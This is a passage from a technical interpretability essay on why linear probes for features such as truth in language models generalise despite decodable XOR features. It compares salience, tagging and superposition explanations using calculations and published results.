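| 2 × length of r | above 99.9% | above 99.99% |

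When r is longer than p, accuracy falls below chance, because the probe relies mainly on a signal that has changed sign. The researcher would not see this problem in the training condition, because the probe is at least 99.87% accurate in every row on fresh inputs where b is still false.

The top row corresponds to Shah's prediction for a probe trained after normalisation has removed p. Such a probe can use only the XOR, so salience cannot help it. Ordinary probes need only a modest difference in salience. In this example, they can reach 98% accuracy when p is 1.5 times as long as r, which makes the variance along p only about twice the variance along r. One commenter had doubted that the difference in spread in Marks's plots was large enough to explain why probes transfer.

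Neuroscientists had already derived an equivalent formula for a different purpose. Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization*, analysed recordings of 929 neurons in five reward-related brain regions of macaques that were choosing between gambles. In their case, a is whether an offer has a high or a low value, and b is whether it appears on the left or the right. They write dL for the part of the distance between high and low offers that is the same on both sides, and dN for the distance that comes from the particular combination of value and side. Apart from a correction for errors in estimating the means, the two formulas agree if

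|p|² − |r|² = dL²/4 and |p|² + |r|² = (dL² + dN²)/4

Johnston and colleagues estimated these distances from the recordings and predicted how often a decoder trained on left offers would misjudge the value of right offers. The predictions were nearly identical to the error rates of real decoders. This match is good evidence that the geometry captures what matters for transfer, especially since the formula assumes a decoder that compares means, while the real decoders were support vector machines, which maximise the gap between the two groups.

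However, their model cannot produce below-chance accuracy. It starts from a rectangle and moves each corner the same distance in an independent random direction. These shifts lengthen p and r equally, but p also contains the side of the rectangle, so p is never shorter than r. The greater salience of basic features is therefore built into the model.

Transfer can also fail because b itself shifts the probe's scores, which has nothing to do with XORs. Suppose |p| = 6s and |r| = 3s, which gives almost perfect transfer in the table, but b has a strong effect of its own (|q| = 10s) and q overlaps slightly with p (a cosine of 0.2). When b changes, all the scores shift in the same direction, which puts many inputs without a above the threshold and lowers accuracy to about 84%. Resetting the threshold to the middle of the new scores fixes this, but no threshold would help if the probe's signal had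 vanished or changed sign.

### Does salience remove the problem or only soften it?

Marks expected XORs to still harm probes somewhat even if they are not very salient. Shah suggested two reasons they might not. A probe might rely almost entirely on a once a is twice as salient as the XOR, though he guessed that this was not the explanation and did not know what the theory of linear probes predicts. Or the probe might pick up part of the XOR and still classify every input correctly, but with less confidence, because the reversed XOR is too weak to outweigh a.

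The calculation supports the second possibility. When p is twice as long as r, the XOR still makes up a fifth of the squared length of w, so the probe does use it. The change in b reduces the signal from |p|² + |r|² to |p|² − |r|², which is 60% of its original size and still large enough for high accuracy at this noise level. With less noise, p can be closer in length to r. When p is 1.2 times as long as r, for example, increasing |r| from 3s to 10s raises the accuracy from 80% to 99.8%.

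But training and test data usually differ in many features, as Marks stressed. Suppose k features change at once, each with an interaction vector of length |r|, all orthogonal to one another and to p. The signal becomes |p|² − k|r|². With |p| = 6s and |r| = 3s, accuracy is 99.3% when two features change, 87% when three change and 50% when four change. This matches the gradual loss of accuracy that researchers see in practice. Making p more salient than the interactions by a fixed factor therefore doesn't guarantee transfer. In the earlier example with |p| = 10s and |r| = 3s, where the variance along p is ten times as large as along r, eleven simultaneous changes would reduce the probe's accuracy almost to chance.

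Features that stay constant across both datasets help the probe. If every text is in English, the probe cannot distinguish a from the XOR of a with "is in English", so the interaction vector of that pair counts as part of p. Three such constant features, with interaction vectors as long as the feature's own vector, would double the measured length of p. Some of the apparent salience of basic features might therefore come from studying them in narrow datasets. This explanation requires XORs of three features to be less salient than XORs of two, because otherwise the constant features would lengthen the measured r by just as much. A researcher could test it by measuring p and r again on more varied text, where the gap between them should shrink if this explanation is right.

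Varying the training data helps a probe more than Marks suggested. He concluded that a good probe requires data that are diverse in every feature the model encodes. If b is true in a share g of the training inputs, regardless of a, the difference between the group means points along p + (2g − 1)r. Even when p and r are both 3s long, accuracy on inputs where b is true rises from 50% when g is 0 to 68% when g is 10% and 91% when g is 25%. Many features vary at least this much in ordinary text. The difficulty remains for features that are constant in the training data.

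Shah argued that this is ordinary spurious correlation and compared it to a failure that he and his colleagues had described in game-playing agents. In one simple game, monsters are almost always present during training, so the agent learns to value shields and keeps collecting them when there are no monsters. Here too, the failure appears when a feature that hardly varied in training changes. Marks answered that an ordinary correlation explains this case, since shields and high scores go together during training. He predicted that the agent would stop collecting shields if they stopped being useful while the monsters remained.

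An XOR could mislead the agent even then. While monsters are always present, "monster present XOR high score" is true exactly when the score is low. An agent that learned to make this XOR false would pursue high scores in training and low scores once the monsters disappeared. Marks thought he mostly did not need to worry about such cases, but he was not certain and said the answer might depend on details of the setting. Shah again answered that these odd XORs are probably not very salient.

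### A faint signal can still be clean

The calculation so far assumes equal noise in every direction. Real activations vary for many reasons besides a and b, and more in some directions than in others. A probe that can use large weights can amplify a faint signal, so its accuracy depends on the signal's size relative to the noise along the same direction.

Marks and Tegmark compare two probes that make the difference clear. One uses the difference between the group means as its direction. The other multiplies this difference by the inverse of the noise covariance matrix Σ, which gives less weight to noisy directions. The corrected version is known as linear discriminant analysis. Its direction in the present case is Σ⁻¹(p − r), and the signal on inputs where b is true becomes

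pᵀΣ⁻¹p − rᵀΣ⁻¹r

This has the same form as |p|² − |r|², but with noise-weighted lengths. If the noise is independent along the directions of p and r, their noise-weighted lengths, P and R, are their ordinary lengths divided by the standard deviation of the noise in each direction. The accuracy is then Φ((P² − R²)/√(P² + R²)).

If |p| = 10s and |r| = 3s as before, but the noise has a standard deviation of 4s along p and s along r, the variance is 116s² along p and 10s² along r. This makes a almost twelve times as salient as the XOR. However, the XOR has the larger noise-weighted length, with R = 3 compared with P = 2.5 for a.

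| Probe for a, trained where b is false | Accuracy where b is false | Accuracy where b is true |
|---|---|---|
| difference of means | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| corrected for noise | above 99.99% | 24% |

The corrected probe looks better on data like its training data but fails badly when b changes. Its weight along r is nearly five times its weight along p. Marks and Tegmark recommend the correction only for test data from the same distribution as the training data, and this example shows one reason why.

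Whether XOR directions in language models are unusually clean is a separate empirical question. Marks's near-perfect accuracies do not answer it, because accuracy is nearly the same for all noise-weighted lengths above about 3. His plots do not answer it either, because they show total variance. However, his truth probe transferred from Alice's statements to Bob's, which suggests that P exceeds R for this pair of features, whatever the ordinary lengths are. The account thus contains two claims, that basic features vary more and that they stand out more clearly from the noise. If the probe corrects for noise, transfer depends on the second.

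Most probes fall between these two extremes. Adding a constant to the noise variance in every direction is a standard way to keep the weights small. In the example, adding 10s² raises the accuracy where b is true from 24% to 97%. Logistic regression, which Marks used, behaves much like the corrected probe when the two groups overlap and data are plentiful. With 2,400 training examples in 5,120 dimensions, however, a flat boundary can usually separate the groups perfectly. Logistic regression without a penalty then approaches the boundary with the widest margin, as Marks and Tegmark point out. That boundary has the shortest weight vector that scores every training example correctly by at least a set amount, so ordinary length matters again. The objection from clean XORs therefore applies most strongly to probes with abundant data and little regularisation.

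### Why some XORs are salient

Some XORs are strongly represented. In Marks's statements about cities, a plain statement is true when it pairs a city with its own country, and a negated one is true when it pairs the city with a different country. Whether the city and country match is therefore the XOR of "is true" and "contains not". A language model has an obvious reason to encode this, because it helps predict which country follows a city's name.

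Marks and Tegmark's plots suggest that the relative salience of truth and this XOR changes within a single model. The direction from false to true is p − r for plain statements and p + r for negated ones. If p and r are orthogonal, the cosine of the angle between these directions is

(|p|² − |r|²) / (|p|² + |r|²)

The formula gives a value close to 1 when p is much longer than r, 0 when the two are equally long, and close to −1 when r is much longer. In the early layers of Llama 2 13B, plain and negated statements separate in opposite directions. The directions then rotate until they are roughly at right angles, and in later layers they align. By this formula, the XOR is at first more salient than truth, then equally salient, and finally less salient.

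Comparisons between numbers show a similar change with model size. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separate in the opposite direction from those of the form "x is smaller than y", while in the 70-billion-parameter model both separate in a common direction. In the smaller model, whether the first number is larger would be more salient than truth, even though it is the XOR of truth and the word "smaller". This evidence comes from reading two-dimensional plots rather than measuring p and r, but it counts against any simple rule that a feature we would call basic is always more salient than an XOR.

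Marks raised this kind of case with Shah as a difficulty for by-product explanations. If XORs arise by accident, and accidental features have low salience, these explanations struggle to account for salient XORs. Shah answered that the salient XORs are the ones useful to the network, and that by-product explanations only need to cover the rest. So the network could treat some XORs as basic features. One example is truth in the original contrast-consistent search, which is the XOR of a question's correct answer and the "Yes" or "No" that follows it.

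The answer is reasonable, but it makes the account harder to refute. If researchers judge an XOR useful because it is strong, or a by-product because it is faint, the account fits any observation. Researchers can test the account only if they measure usefulness separately from strength, for example by removing a direction from the activations and recording how much the model's predictions worsen.

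Marks also argued that, even on this view, something inside the network must make it write some features strongly and others weakly. He suggested that the weights that compute basic features might be larger, and that researchers could use this difference to tell basic and derived features apart. Shah agreed that this was worth investigating, but added that derived features might instead share their dimensions with more features and so have more interference. He did not mind if Marks called this "tracking", but he thought it would arise by default, without any active bookkeeping.

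## The tagging account: the network marks basic directions and reweights them

Marks also considered a more elaborate explanation for why basic features are stronger than their combinations. On this tagging hypothesis, the network records somewhere that a and b are basic. When it computes their XOR, it uses this record to weaken the XOR's direction. If a combination should count as a feature in its own right, the network marks it as basic too and strengthens its direction.

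Marks thought this was too neat to be what real language models do. But if it were true, researchers who found the record could use it to list all of a model's basic features, instead of guessing at features and training a probe for each.

The best argument for tagging is the counting problem that Marks's experiments raised. Llama 2 has room for the XOR of every pair among 100 features, but if a later layer combined those XORs, there would be about four million XORs of up to four features. Something must stop the process after pairs, and Marks doubted that it stops because further XORs would be useless. A rule such as "combine basic features, but not XORs" seems to require information about which directions are basic.

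The argument assumes that the network combines features indiscriminately. Shah pointed out that a network that only combines other features with "contains *not*" would never produce XORs of many features. Applying the operation twice returns the original feature, because (x XOR not) XOR not equals x. This narrower operation could explain some of Marks's results, but not the XOR of "true" and "banana".

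### What tagging would require

The network would have to store the marks, read them when it computes a combination, scale the result, and mark new features when appropriate, such as a useful conjunction like "New York".

A layer can easily set a feature's strength when it first writes the feature. A neuron that computes a AND b adds a fixed vector to the residual stream whenever it is active, and a shorter vector makes the feature weaker. Weakening a direction later is harder because layers only add to the stream, so a later layer would have to measure the XOR and add its negative. The normalisation before each layer doesn't do this, because it rescales the whole vector, apart from a fixed factor for each coordinate.

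Consulting a mark could work as follows. Let t be 1 if both features are basic and 0 otherwise. A ReLU neuron with the input

f₁ + f₂ + t − 2

outputs f₁ AND f₂ if t is 1, and always outputs 0 if t is 0. However, the neuron's input weights already determine which two features it reads. If "contains *not*" is basic on one input, it is basic on every input, so t never changes for this neuron. The network could achieve the same thing by not having the neuron at all when t is 0.

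### Does the mark have to be an activation?

If the same directions are basic on every input, the weights are the natural place to mark them, because weights stay the same after training while activations vary between inputs. A layer whose neurons have input weights along p and q but none along r will combine a and b without using their XOR. Training would have done the marking, so the model would not need to look up a record while processing text.

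For single words, the model's embedding table provides some of the basic directions that later layers start from, by assigning a fixed vector to each token. The table does not encode whether a statement is true, yet Marks could also decode XORs that involve truth. Some layer must therefore have computed truth, and later layers must have combined it with other features.

Fixed weights thus answer the counting argument, although they still contain information about which directions are basic. A list of those directions would be harder to obtain, because researchers would have to examine the input weights of thousands of neurons to work out which directions each one responds to.

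The network needs an activation to record a feature's status only if that status depends on the text. Suppose a prompt defines a "blick" as a card that is red or even-numbered but not both, and then asks several questions about blicks. The XOR now works as a unit, but the weights could not have stored the word's meaning in advance. If the XOR of "red" and "even-numbered" became much stronger after the definition, that would suggest that models can promote a combination to a basic feature while processing a prompt, but it wouldn't show that they use a general mark for basic features.

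### Strength as the mark

One commenter asked Marks why a network couldn't just write derived features more weakly, with no record other than their strength. Marks still wanted to know what determines which derived features are strong. Shah answered that training determines this by default, whether or not one calls that "tracking".

Their disagreement is therefore partly about words. The factual question is whether later layers start to treat a feature as basic once its strength passes some threshold, for example by combining it with other features. Otherwise, a later layer's response to a strengthened XOR should grow roughly in proportion to the XOR's strength. A researcher could test this by lengthening r at one layer and measuring how strongly the next layers encode the XOR of a, b and some third feature.

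XORs of many features could also be faint without any mark, since their signals may fade with each further combination. But strength would not reliably identify basic features, because a useful XOR can be very strong and a basic feature that matters little for predicting text can be weak. Sorting directions by strength would rank them by importance, and the ranking would also depend on the dataset the researcher used.

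### Layers that restore a fixed set of features

A more active mechanism comes from work on computation in superposition. Hänni and colleagues construct deep networks that carry out long chains of logical operations on many overlapping features. Each operation adds some interference, and the errors could grow exponentially with depth. To prevent this, they insert a correcting layer after each computing layer. It works in three steps:

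1. It reads every feature on a fixed list by projecting the activation vector onto that feature's direction.
2. It adds each reading, multiplied by a fixed random sign, to a small random set of output coordinates that belong to the feature.
3. It rounds each coordinate to the nearest of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, provided that the error is below 1/3.

With 5,120 coordinates and 16 active features, each feature would get about 18 coordinates. If an active feature has a value of 0.97 instead of 1, rounding restores its coordinates to 1 or −1, and if an inactive feature has a value of 0.04, rounding returns its coordinates to 0.

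An XOR that is not on the list has no coordinates of its own. Its direction overlaps a little with those of many listed features, but rounding removes these overlaps. The output is a sum of fixed vectors, one for each active feature, so the interaction vector r of a and b is zero. The exception is when three active features share a coordinate and have the same sign, because a total of 3 is output as 2. With the numbers above, this happens on about 3% of inputs. An XOR that is on the list is output at full strength.

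Such a layer would do much of what tagging requires, with the marks stored in its weights. It would erase unlisted combinations and keep useful ones strong, and training could promote a combination by adding it to the list. Hänni and colleagues designed the layer to suppress interference and do not connect it to tagging.

A model of Llama 2's size probably couldn't use this exact construction. The proof concerns very large networks and ignores logarithmic factors. Suppose 20,000 features have random directions in 5,120 dimensions and 16 of them are active. The combined reading error at a coordinate then has a standard deviation of about 0.47, so the error exceeds the tolerance of 1/3 at nearly half of the coordinates. A trained network could choose better directions or use more neurons, but the theorem doesn't show that this would be enough.

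The construction also replaces the activation vector at every layer, while a transformer adds to it. If a transformer layer doesn't use an XOR, the XOR stays in the residual stream at its old length and only its share of the total shrinks. Correction would make r itself shorter. In Llama 2 13B, the XOR of truth and "contains *not*" becomes less salient than truth in later layers, but this may not be correction, because Marks and Tegmark's plots don't show whether r shrinks or p grows. Marks also found decodable XORs at layer 14 of 40, so any correction before that point must be incomplete, or the network must keep producing new XORs.

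### Activation plateaus in GPT-2

If a model corrects errors, small disturbances of its activations should have little effect on its output. Stefan Heimersheim tested this on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, in *Interim research report* (2024). He ran ten-token texts through the model. Near the start of the network, he rotated the last token's activation vector in a random direction, keeping its length the same, and measured how much the predicted next-token probabilities changed.

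For activations from real text, the predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, whereas for random vectors with the same mean and covariance they changed immediately. Heimersheim calls the flat region around a real activation an activation plateau. He thinks it arises because a real activation contains perhaps a hundred active features out of some 20,000, while a random disturbance changes many features slightly, and error correction removes these changes until they cross a threshold.

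Hänni and colleagues consider the plateaus weak evidence for error correction, and that seems right. Heimersheim himself warned that GPT-2 might just behave oddly on vectors unlike those it normally produces. Another researcher objected that plateaus should appear even without superposition, in any model that behaves correctly on normal text, is not very sensitive to small changes in its input, and reads information along particular directions.

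*Activation Plateaus (2025)* later showed where the plateaus come from, using GPT-2 Large and pairs of texts that differ only in their last token. The experiment gradually changes an activation from one text's to the other's and measures how close the activations in later layers are to those of each text. For some pairs, the later activations change steadily, but for others they barely change at first, then switch abruptly from resembling one text's to resembling the other's. The switch gets sharper with each layer between the changed activation and the measured one, as one would expect if each layer corrected some of the disturbance.

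The plateaus disappear when the outputs of the MLP layers, which contain the model's neurons, are held at their average over the whole path. Doing the same to the attention layers, which move information between tokens, has little effect. The MLP result is unsurprising, since neurons are a main source of nonlinearity. The attention result is more informative, because attention is also nonlinear and could have produced plateaus. *Characterizing stable regions* (2024) adds that regions of stable output seem much larger than the regions in which a network's neurons act as one linear function, so many neurons can switch on or off without much change in the output.

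None of this separates basic features from derived ones. If a real activation contains the XOR of "Alice" and "not", the centre of the plateau does too, so correction towards that centre would preserve the XOR along with the two features it combines. But the tagging account predicts that later layers remove the XOR and keep the two features.

Heimersheim's other experiment tested more directly whether some directions are special. He moved a real activation towards another real activation or towards a random one. The predictions changed sooner when he moved towards the real one, perhaps because the change was concentrated in fewer features. But he later lost confidence in this result. Lee (2024) found that the comparison was flawed because its directions involved subtracting the original activation, and proposed random directions that do not.

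In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim then used the improved comparison to study directions from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Directions from autoencoders that use fewer directions per activation had a larger effect on the predictions. A direction's influence therefore depends partly on which autoencoder found it, so influence is an unreliable sign that the model treats the direction as basic.

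*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) builds artificial activations out of sparse autoencoder directions and finds that they lack the plateaus of real activations. If layers restored any small set of features from a simple list, and the autoencoder had found those features, the artificial activations should have had plateaus too. The autoencoder may find different directions from the ones the network restores, it may matter which features occur together, or plateaus may have nothing to do with restoring individual features.

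### A separate subspace for marks

The most literal version of tagging reserves part of the residual stream for marks. A single vector t meaning "basic" would not work, because if a, b and their XOR all contribute to an activation, the stream contains the sum of their vectors plus t, and nothing indicates which of them t marks.

Each feature therefore needs its own mark. The network could, for example, multiply every basic feature's vector v by a fixed matrix A and add the result, Av, to the stream. But v and Av would then always occur together, so the mark would become part of the feature's own vector, v + Av, which is just another direction.

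The remaining version of the hypothesis is that all basic features have a component in some shared subspace and derived features do not. A researcher could look for such a subspace using features whose status is known, then check whether it correctly classifies others as basic or derived. It might do so for another reason, such as the same layer having written all the basic features. A stronger test is to remove the subspace from the activations. If the subspace contains the marks, later layers should then stop processing basic features and XORs differently.

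A matrix like A could also complicate the list of basic features that Marks hoped for. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) considers a layer that copies information from the previous token by multiplying it by a fixed matrix. A feature such as "toxic content" then has the direction v at the toxic word and Av at the next word. The paper calls such duplicates echo features. A list of marked directions could contain several entries for the same concept, and removing one direction might leave the others in place.

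### Tags that link words within one text

Language models do seem to use marks for another purpose. Given "Alice lives in Paris and Bob lives in Rome", a model has to keep track of who lives where. As Wattenberg and Viégas describe, Feng and Steinhardt found evidence in 2023 that some transformers do this with ID vectors. Multiplying a token's activation vector t by a certain matrix M gives its ID, and the model treats two tokens as belonging together if

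M t₁ ≈ M t₂

Here, "Alice" and "Paris" would have similar IDs, while "Bob" and "Rome" would share a different one. The IDs can be effectively random from one text to the next, as long as IDs that should not match are far apart. Only whether two IDs match carries information, so the IDs may be hard to find with an ordinary probe or a sparse autoencoder.

This counts against the objection that marks are too elaborate for a neural network to learn, since a model can apparently store a label alongside some content and use it later. But an ID links two words in one text, and it has to be an activation because the links change from text to text. A mark for basic features would sort directions into two permanent classes. So evidence that models use IDs gives little reason to expect marks of that kind.

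### The missing test

No published experiment seems to have tested tagging directly. Researchers could compute the directions p and r from the four group means in Marks's data, then change an activation by the same distance along each. The distance should be large enough to switch feature a from absent to present, since error correction would remove smaller changes along either direction. They could then measure how much of each change remains in later layers. If the network marks basic directions and suppresses the rest, the change along p should persist and the change along r should fade. If basic features are stronger only because earlier layers write them with larger weights, later layers should preserve both changes about equally.

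## The superposition account: XORs as a by-product of shared neurons

Neither salience nor tagging explains why a model would contain the XOR of two unrelated words. Hoagy, a commenter on Marks's post, suggested that the model may compute only a and b. Because it uses some of the same attention heads and neurons for both, it computes a slightly differently when b is present. This systematic difference is an interaction vector, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, a probe can detect it.

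Hoagy expected such side effects because a network that tolerates them can fit more computation into the same number of layers than one that computes every feature independently. If the hypothesis is right, XORs should also be less salient than basic features, which agrees with Marks's PCA plots. Hoagy pointed out that this is weak evidence, however, since XORs would probably be less salient even if they weren't by-products.

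### How two features interfere

An attention head divides a fixed amount of attention among the tokens. Suppose "Alice" and "not" each have a weight of 2, and the other tokens have a total weight of 8. Without "not", "Alice" gets 2/10 of the attention, or 20%. With "not", it gets 2/12, or about 17%, so the head passes on a weaker signal for "Alice".

A single head like this doesn't make the XOR decodable. Its output is a weighted average of three vectors, for "Alice", "not" and the rest, so the four group means lie in a plane. In this example r equals −(p + q)/10, which is far too short for a probe to read the XOR within that plane. If a second head gives the two words different weights, the four means of the combined output will generally no longer lie in one plane.

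Neurons can interfere in a similar way. For example, a ReLU neuron might receive the input f₁ + f₂ + c, where f₁ and f₂ are 1 when their features are present and 0 when they are absent, and c is the bias plus the neuron's other inputs.

| c | Output for neither / one / both | Entry in p | Entry in r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 / 1.5 / 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0 / 0.5 / 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| −1 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
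| −1.5 | 0 / 0 / 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| −2.5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron contributes to r only when some combinations of the two features put its input above zero and others put it below. If all four combinations give a positive input, the neuron just adds, and if all four give a negative input, it outputs zero. Because c depends on all the other features, a third feature unrelated to a or b can move the neuron into or out of the range where a and b interact.

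Marks had considered a related explanation and gave it the most weight, though it did not satisfy him. Some conjunctions are useful for a model to compute, such as "the first name is Michael and the last name is Jordan". A probe can then read the XOR of the two names by adding their directions and subtracting a large enough multiple of the conjunction's direction. For an arbitrary pair of features a and b, such as "Alice" and "not", the model may not compute the conjunction. But it could have many features that each correlate slightly more with the conjunction than a and b alone do, and a probe could add them up. Marks found it surprising that there would be enough of these features. If neurons are shared, however, every neuron whose inputs fall on both sides of its threshold is one of them.

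### Computing every AND at once

Hänni and colleagues showed how much a layer can compute by sharing neurons. In their task, Universal AND, each input has m yes-or-no features, of which at most s are present. A single layer of ReLU neurons must make the AND of every pair of features linearly readable with an error below ε. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair, or 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

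Their construction needs far fewer when m is large:

1. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features, all with weight 1.
2. Each neuron has a bias of −1, so it outputs the number of present features in its subset minus 1, or 0 if there are none.
3. To read the AND of two features, one averages the outputs of all neurons whose subsets contain both.

With a bias of −1, each neuron is at the point in the table above where two features interact most strongly. If both features of a pair are present, every neuron in the average outputs at least 1. If only one is present, a neuron in the average outputs 0 unless its subset contains another feature that is present.

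Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and each feature has a 5% chance of being in any given subset. Two features then share about 25 neurons. When five features are present in total, the average readings are as follows.

| Of the two features | Average reading of their AND |
|---|---|
| both are present | 1.15 |
| one is present | 0.20 |
| neither is present | 0.02 |

A threshold between 0.2 and 1.15 separates the cases on average, but each average covers only 25 neurons, so some pairs will do worse. The construction needs sparse features because if 50 features were present instead of five, a pair with only one feature present would read about 2.45, which is above that range.

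In the proof, each feature connects to each neuron with probability (log m)²/√d, where d is the number of neurons. Two features then share about (log m)⁴ neurons, while three share only about (log m)⁶/√d, which shrinks as the layer grows. So in a wide enough layer, the neurons shared by a given pair rarely receive a third feature that is present.

### Random weights are enough

Training is unlikely to produce exactly these subsets and biases, so Hänni and colleagues' result for random weights is more relevant to Marks's puzzle. They show that a sufficiently wide layer also makes every AND readable when its weights are drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and its biases are set to zero.

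The readout for a pair of features depends only on the signs of the neurons' weights. It adds the outputs of neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign, subtracts the outputs of neurons whose weights for them have opposite signs, and rescales the result. To see why this works, we can first assume that all weights are +1 or −1 and ignore other features.

- If both features are present, same-sign neurons receive +2 or −2 and output 2 or 0, which averages to 1. Opposite-sign neurons receive 0 and output 0. The difference is 1.
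- If one feature is present, both kinds of neuron receive +1 or −1 and output 1 or 0, for an average of 1/2. The difference is 0.
- If neither is present, all neurons output 0.

The difference therefore equals the AND. Other features add noise to each neuron, but this averages out over many neurons, so the error falls roughly as 1/√d.

XOR equals f₁ + f₂ − 2(f₁ AND f₂), so it can be read from the layer too. If the readings of f₁, f₂ and f₁ AND f₂ are each off by less than ε, the reading of XOR is off by less than 4ε. No part of the layer has to be built specifically for XOR or for this pair of features.

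Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain Marks's findings. They also warn, more generally, that even a direction that explains, say, 80% of the variance may not be strong evidence that the model uses the corresponding concept.

The group had also tested the idea informally. They trained narrow one-layer networks to output all pairwise ANDs, and others to output all pairwise XORs. They then replaced the first layer with random weights, froze it and trained only the readout. The errors were about as small as before, but the group considered this weak evidence because it was unclear how small an error should count as success.

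The theorem does not fully cover Marks's experiment, because the theorem's readout uses the layer's weights, while a probe has to find a direction from labelled examples. Shi and colleagues note that the version with random subsets gives no guarantee for a probe that learns from limited data.

### How many neurons does it take?

The number of neurons needed depends mainly on how the features enter the layer. If each of the m features has its own input coordinate, the construction with random subsets needs about (log m)⁸/ε² neurons, up to a constant. This number grows very slowly with m, but it is already enormous for a million features, where Shi and colleagues calculate that the factor (log₂ m)⁸ alone is about 25 billion. An error of 0.1 multiplies that by 100, so the formula gives about 2.5 trillion neurons, while using one neuron per pair would take only 500 billion. The theorem describes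 what happens in the limit and is not a practical estimate.

In a language model, the features probably reach a layer already in superposition. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the theorem by Hänni and colleagues gives about √m/ε² neurons for this case, while their abstract gives m^(2/3). A rough calculation supports m^(2/3). If the feature directions are random, each reading of a feature is off by about 1/√d, and each neuron adds up the readings of about m/√d features. The combined error is about √(m/d^1.5), which is small only if d exceeds m^(2/3). Carefully chosen directions might work with a smaller d.

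Layers with dense random weights avoid this problem. Their neurons act directly on the activation vector, so interference comes only from the features that are present, not from errors in reading every feature. Hänni and colleagues conclude that d such neurons can make all pairwise ANDs readable for any number of features polynomial in d, provided few features are present at once and the input vectors have nearly the same length.

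This seems at first to contradict a limit from *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024). The paper shows that computing k features in superposition takes at least on the order of √(k log k) neurons, and gives a construction that needs about √k · log k. A layer of n neurons can therefore compute at most about n²/log n features. Up to an unknown constant factor, this is two or three million features for 5,120 neurons, about the number of pairs among 2,000 or 2,500 features.

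| What the layer must do | How the features enter | Neurons, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| make all pairwise ANDs of m features readable | one coordinate each | (log m)⁸/ε² |
| the same | in superposition | √m/ε² or m^(2/3), without logarithmic factors |
| compute any chosen list of k ANDs | in superposition | between √(k log k) and √k log k |

The two results concern different tasks. Adler and Shavit require a single architecture that can compute any ordered list of ANDs when its parameters are set accordingly. Their lower bound comes from counting the bits needed to specify the list. A random layer instead makes all pairs readable, and whoever builds the readout chooses which pair to read. Shi and colleagues also point out that the bound does not apply to a fixed collection such as all pairs.

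By-product XORs can thus outnumber the combinations a network could select for use, but the limits on linear reading still apply to them. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Garg and others that, to recover every combination of the features present, a single linear map needs a number of dimensions nearly quadratic in the number of those features. The square root of 5,120 is about 72, which suggests that in 5,120 dimensions it becomes difficult to read every combination accurately with a linear map once several dozen features are present, although constants could shift this figure considerably.

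### How fast the signal fades

The theorems show that XORs can be readable, but they don't show how strong the XORs are compared with the features. The following estimate is an original calculation, not a published result.

Code the features as +1 and −1 again, and let a ReLU neuron receive w₁a + w₂b + z. Here z is the combined contribution of all other features, treated as Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation g. Write u for w₁a + w₂b. If u is small compared with g, the neuron's output averaged over the noise is approximately

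g/√(2π) + u/2 + u²/(2g√(2π))

Since a² = b² = 1, squaring u gives w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂ab. The neuron's entries in the main-effect and interaction vectors are therefore

- w₁/2 in p,
- w₁w₂/(g√(2π)) in r.

If the neuron receives N features with equal weights, g is about √N times one weight, and the ratio of r to p is about 0.8/√N. For 100 features the ratio is about 0.08, so a feature shifts the activations about 12 times as far as an XOR does and contributes about 160 times as much variance.

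An exact count for 100 features with weights of 1 confirms the estimate. The four combinations of a and b fall on both sides of the threshold only if the other 98 features cancel exactly, 49 against 49. The probability of this is 8.04%, which equals the ratio of r to p. The proof by Hänni and colleagues contains the same square root in the sparse case, where the signal for a pair falls as 1/√s, where s is the number of features present.

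XORs of more than two features are weaker still. The signal for four features, relative to that for one, is about 0.8/N^1.5, or 0.0008 for 100 features. The signal for three features is zero in a neuron without a bias. This is because ReLU(x) equals (x + |x|)/2, where x contributes only single features and |x| contributes only combinations of an even number of features, since it doesn't change when all the features switch sign. With a bias, the relative signal for three features is roughly 1/N. These results support Shah's guess that accidental XORs weaken as more features are involved. They could also explain why a network would have many XORs of pairs but few XORs of XORs, even without any record of which features are basic.

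A faint XOR can still be readable if enough neurons carry it. The length of r grows as √d in a layer of d neurons with random weights, while the noise along its direction stays about the same. If a probe cancels the main effects of the other features, the remaining noise comes from all the other combinations and is about 0.3g. Its accuracy is then approximately Φ(1.32√d/N). For 5,000 neurons this gives:

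| Varying features N | Length of r ÷ length of p | Accuracy on the XOR |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.16 | 99.99% |
| 50 | 0.11 | 97% |
| 100 | 0.08 | 83% |
| 400 | 0.04 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 54% |

A probe could still get 75% accuracy in the last two rows by computing OR, so an experiment like Marks's would not be able to detect the XOR. To keep the accuracy constant, the number of neurons has to grow as N², as the number of pairs does.

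These figures are for features that are present half the time. For sparse features, the number present at once matters more than the total. If s features are present, the ratio is about 0.4/√s, so having 25 sparse features present at once gives the same ratio of 0.08 as having 100 dense features in total. A model could have 100,000 features and still produce readable XORs if only a few dozen of them were present on any input.

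### Why short, uniform texts may help

Most features in Marks's statements never vary. Every statement is in English, is about a city and ends in a full stop. These constant features shift each neuron towards or away from its threshold but add no noise.

In the extreme case, only a and b vary among the 100 equally weighted features that each neuron receives. About five in six neurons then stay on one side of the threshold for all four combinations of a and b, so they contribute nothing to r. The rest contribute strongly, because no noise blurs the threshold. Over the whole layer, the ratio of r to p is about 0.5/N^(1/4). For 100 features this is 0.16, twice the earlier figure. For 10,000 features it is 0.05, about six times the earlier 0.008.

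By-product XORs should therefore be easiest to find in short texts that all follow one template. That would fit both Marks's near-perfect probes and the failed attempt with Amazon reviews, although the two experiments also used different models. A better test would measure r for one model and one pair of features as the surrounding text becomes more varied.

### Roger's random networks

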